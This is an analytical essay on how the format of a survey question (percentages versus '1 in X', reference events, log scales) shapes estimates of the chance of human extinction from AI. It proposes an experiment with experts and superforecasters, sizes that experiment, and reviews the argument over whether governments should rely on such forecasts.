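Psychologists have tested reference events, like the lightning deaths in the second public survey, on ordinary hazards. Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, ran three experiments in which people estimated risks on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some participants saw a risk ladder, which gives the likelihoods of other risks for comparison, or a simpler set of comparison risks. These comparisons tended to reduce gross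 overestimates of rare events and had less effect on estimates of more likely events. They did not weaken the strong effect of the choice of scale.

This suggests that the examples and the 1-in-X format could each have lowered the public's extinction estimates, and that the choice of format can still distort answers when a survey includes examples.

The range of examples also matters because several members of the public simply chose the rarest event on the list. A list that runs evenly from coin flips to lottery jackpots gives less of a hint about the expected answer. Researchers could also give randomly assigned groups lists with different rarest events. If people give lower estimates when the rarest event is less likely, they are using that event as an anchor.

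*The Improbability Scale* proposes a scale with equal space for each factor of ten in probability. An event with probability p is at −log₁₀(p), so a certain event is at 0, one in ten is at 1 and one in a million is at 6. The table places estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 among some of the paper's examples.

| Event or estimate | Position on the scale |
|---|---|
| Rolling a 7 with two dice | 0.8 |
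| AI extinction: experts (3%) | 1.5 |
| AI extinction: public, in percentages (2%) | 1.7 |
| AI extinction: superforecasters (0.38%) | 2.4 |
| Tomorrow is your birthday | 2.6 |
| Being struck by lightning within a year | 5.4 |
| Drawing a royal flush in five cards | 5.8 |
| AI extinction: public, as 1 in X (1 in 30 million) | 7.5 |
| Winning the Powerball jackpot | 8.1 |

The experts' and superforecasters' medians would be less than three millimetres apart on a ten-centimetre line from 0 to 100%. They would be nine millimetres apart on a line of the same length that ran from 0 to 10 on this scale, and the public's two answers would be almost six centimetres apart.

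No one seems to have tested whether this scale makes estimates more accurate. The nearest evidence comes from the magnifying-glass scale, which is logarithmic below 1% and brought estimates of the chance of sextuplets much closer to the truth. A logarithmic scale can also create bias. Someone who marks the middle to mean "medium" answers 1 in 1,000 if the scale ends at one in a million, but about 1 in 32,000 if it ends at one in a billion. Randomly assigning respondents to scales with different lower limits would reveal this bias.

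In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute listed finding better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts as a possible next project. One reader suggested having people first choose a range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then a number within it. The researcher would still decide which ranges to offer, so this method needs the same check.

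There is less evidence that training helps. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed that forecasters practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. They acknowledged that, after a century of research, it is still hard to get training in one subject to improve judgment in another. Training did not remove the effect of the scale among the clinicians who judged violence risk. A good test would be to train people on some rare hazards, such as lightning and bee stings, and measure their accuracy on others.

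Karger and Tetlock helped run the tournament a few months after making these proposals. But Karger told Rodriguez that the tournament "largely papered over" the question of how to elicit good forecasts and used the standard approach.

### Methods that only make answers more consistent

The most direct way to expose a mismatch is to ask the same person for the probability as a percentage and as odds, then show them both answers. Someone who wrote 2% and later 1 in 30 million would see that 2% means 1 in 50, and could say which answer is closer to what they think. If they couldn't choose, that would suggest they had no number in mind.

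*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends presenting statistics in more than one format, because people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than 5%. It also advises against comparing 1-in-X figures with different values of X, which respondents had to do with the public survey's examples. Researchers could avoid this by giving every example as a number out of 10 million, such as about 33 for death by lightning and 1 for a newborn becoming president.

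Logical checks catch other mistakes. Extinction can't be more likely by 2050 than by 2100, and it can't be more likely than catastrophe unless the person expects a very slow decline. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give the example of someone who rates war in the next three years as less likely than war in any one of those years. They consider such checks especially valuable for extreme events, where accuracy is hard to measure. The questions should appear separately, though, because people who see all the dates together can put their numbers in the right order whatever they believe.

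These checks can't detect when a format changes every answer by the same factor. In both surveys, the public's median for AI extinction was lower than its median for extinction from any cause, so both pairs of medians pass, even though the estimates fell by almost six orders of magnitude.

Researchers can also give forecasters a probability, such as 1%, and ask them to name the outcome that has it, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest. The outcome could be a death toll. If a superforecaster gave the tournament's medians for 2100, 2.13% for an AI catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, the death toll they think AI has a 1% chance of reaching should be between a tenth of humanity and nearly everyone. An answer of ten thousand people would contradict those probabilities.

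Researchers can compare extinction with a lottery instead of asking people for a number. They ask which is more likely, AI extinction by 2100 or drawing the only red ball from an urn of 100, then change the number of balls until the person can't choose. In such comparisons, researchers often offer a prize if the event the person picks happens, but they can't do this for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect it.

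*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that specialists in oesophageal cancer often found the lotteries used to elicit their probabilities hard to imagine, because these involved rare or unethical situations. The specialists also struggled to picture a hundred patients with a particular set of features, because the disease is uncommon in the Netherlands. When they marked several probabilities on a plain line from 0 to 1, they seemed to space the marks neatly. Extinction is even harder to picture, so lotteries and frequencies, such as the number of cases out of a hundred, may not make its probability any easier to estimate.

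### An experiment on experts and superforecasters

To separate format effects from real disagreement, researchers could ask experts and superforecasters for the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. A random half of each group would answer in percentages and the other half as 1 in X. Each person would also be separately randomly assigned to see no reference events, only rare ones, or a list from common to rare. Everyone would also estimate the probabilities of some rare hazards with known rates.

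The most important result would be whether changing the format shifts experts' estimates more than superforecasters'. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the gap between the two groups' percentage answers is the same as in the tournament.

| Explanation | Effect of changing from percentages to odds | Experts' odds divided by superforecasters', in the odds format |
|---|---|---|
| Real disagreement and no format effect | Neither group moves | 8.1 |
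| Real disagreement and an equal format effect | Both groups move by the same factor | 8.1 |
| The percentage format creates half the gap | Experts fall 0.45 orders of magnitude further | 2.9 |
| The percentage format creates the whole gap | Experts fall 0.91 orders further | 1 |
| The percentage format hides some disagreement | Superforecasters fall further | More than 8.1 |

Even if the gap between experts and superforecasters disappeared in the odds format, the percentage format might not have caused it. Both groups might have picked the rarest event on the list, giving the same answer despite holding different beliefs. Answers from people who saw no list would help to rule this out. Answers about hazards with known rates would show which format produces more accurate estimates, and whether experts overestimate small probabilities more than superforecasters do.

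Comparing the lists would help separate learning from anchoring. If people learn from the examples, their estimates of the known hazards should improve, and both lists should produce similar extinction estimates. If they anchor on the examples, the list of rare events should produce lower estimates. Based on Persoskie and Downs's results, the format effect should be about the same whichever list people see.

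In the FAQ by AI Impacts, Katja Grace gives reasons to expect AI researchers' answers to change little. Someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to write a whole number would probably choose 0 or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny probability. And if thinking about rare events makes people lower their estimates, researchers who have thought a lot about AI's effects should give lower answers than the rest. Their answers are instead similar or somewhat higher.

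These arguments are good ones against the idea that 5% usually means one in a million, but they are weaker against a tenfold inflation, which could turn a belief of 0.5% into an answer of 5%. People who have thought a lot about AI may also have become interested in it because they were worried. Grace points out that the huge fall in the public's estimates has been observed only once, which is a good reason to repeat the test with experts.

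### How many people it would take

The core of the experiment has four cells: experts and superforecasters, each answering in percentages or odds. The researchers compare the experts' change with the superforecasters' change, so random variation in all four cells adds to the uncertainty. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people per cell is:

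n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of answers within each cell. Half the gap between the groups is about 0.45 orders of magnitude. If s is 1.2 orders of magnitude, the experiment needs about 220 people per cell, or about 890 in all, compared with 169 in the whole tournament.

The tournament's published results suggest a slightly larger spread. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that a quarter of the AI experts answered 0.25% or less and a quarter 12% or more. If log-odds follow a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.29, which raises the total to about 1,030 people.

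The starting gap could be larger in a survey without months of discussion. Karger told Rodriguez that the tournament's first private forecasts had medians of 6% for AI experts and 0.5% for superforecasters, about 1.1 orders of magnitude apart. Detecting half of that gap would take about 600 people if their answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 orders of magnitude.

The calculation compares average log-odds, so the researchers would have to decide in advance what to do with answers of 0. They could compare medians instead, but would need about 57% more people if the answers follow a bell curve.

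Finding enough superforecasters would be the main difficulty. The tournament had 89 and LEAP has about 60. If each person answers in only one format, the experiment needs more than 220 superforecasters to detect half the tournament's gap, no matter how many experts take part.

The experiment needs far fewer participants if everyone answers in both formats, because each person's two answers can be compared with each other. The higher the correlation between the two answers, the fewer participants it needs. The correlation is 1 if the differences between people's estimates are the same in both formats, and 0 if a person's answer in one format doesn't help predict their answer in the other.

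| Design | Total people if the standard deviation is 1.2 | Total people if it is 1.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person answers in one format | 890 | 1,030 |
| Both formats, correlation of 0.5 | 220 | 260 |
| Both formats, correlation of 0.8 | 90 | 100 |

An expert who writes 3% and is then asked for 1 in X may remember the first answer and convert it to 1 in 33, which would hide any format effect. Others may take the second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Zhu and colleagues put three other surveys between their two formats, and a gap of several weeks would also help with extinction questions. However, a longer gap gives people more time to drop out, and half of the tournament's experts dropped out. Researchers should also randomise the order of the formats and have some people answer twice in the same format as a control.

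### Should governments use these estimates at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are far too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining counts of small impacts with physics. There are no similar past cases of human extinction from AI and no reliable theory of it, so they regard the numbers as guesses. They think a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the release of open AI models, owes those people a justification that doesn't rest on a guess.

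They also argue that a forecaster's track record can't make these guesses trustworthy. They imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Showing that the first is better would take on the order of 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic score and a trillion with a squared-error score. By comparison, Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions.

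These numbers are so large mainly because only 1% of the imagined events have probabilities below 1%, where the two forecasters differ. Researchers can detect overestimation of rare events much faster by choosing only rare events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, their estimates look too high, because events that really had a 1% chance would produce that result only about 5% of the time. But someone who is accurate about lightning may still be badly wrong about AI, and no scoring method solves that problem.

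Forecasters reply that governments can't avoid making estimates. Karger told Rodriguez that people in policy debates already assume the risks are large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. Stating a number lets people see where they disagree and track how opinion changes, as economists have done with inflation forecasts for decades. Grace argues that deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is always a bet on the future. She would rather use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision, but she treats the survey's figures as rough estimates that need more analysis.

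Some evidence suggests that numerical forecasts can be useful for rare or distant events. The Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities, cites a four-year geopolitical forecasting experiment that found that asking experts for numbers added useful information. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation. However, forecasters could learn from past cases of these events, so this evidence doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection.

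A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the essay can claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. They favour policies that would help across a range of risk levels, and think forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's economic effects, can be useful.

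A particular policy should be judged by how much it would reduce the risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose asking forecasters for the probability of a disaster with the policy and without it, then subtracting. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. With eight billion people alive, it would save 24 million lives on average if the experts' estimate of 3% is right, and 3 million if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because, with billions of lives at stake, even a guess of 1% can seem to justify drastic measures.

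But many policies would be worth their cost at either figure, so a government could often act without deciding between the experts and the superforecasters. The effect of the answer format would be much harder to ignore if it were as large as it was among the public. At 1 in 30 million, the same policy would save about 27 lives.
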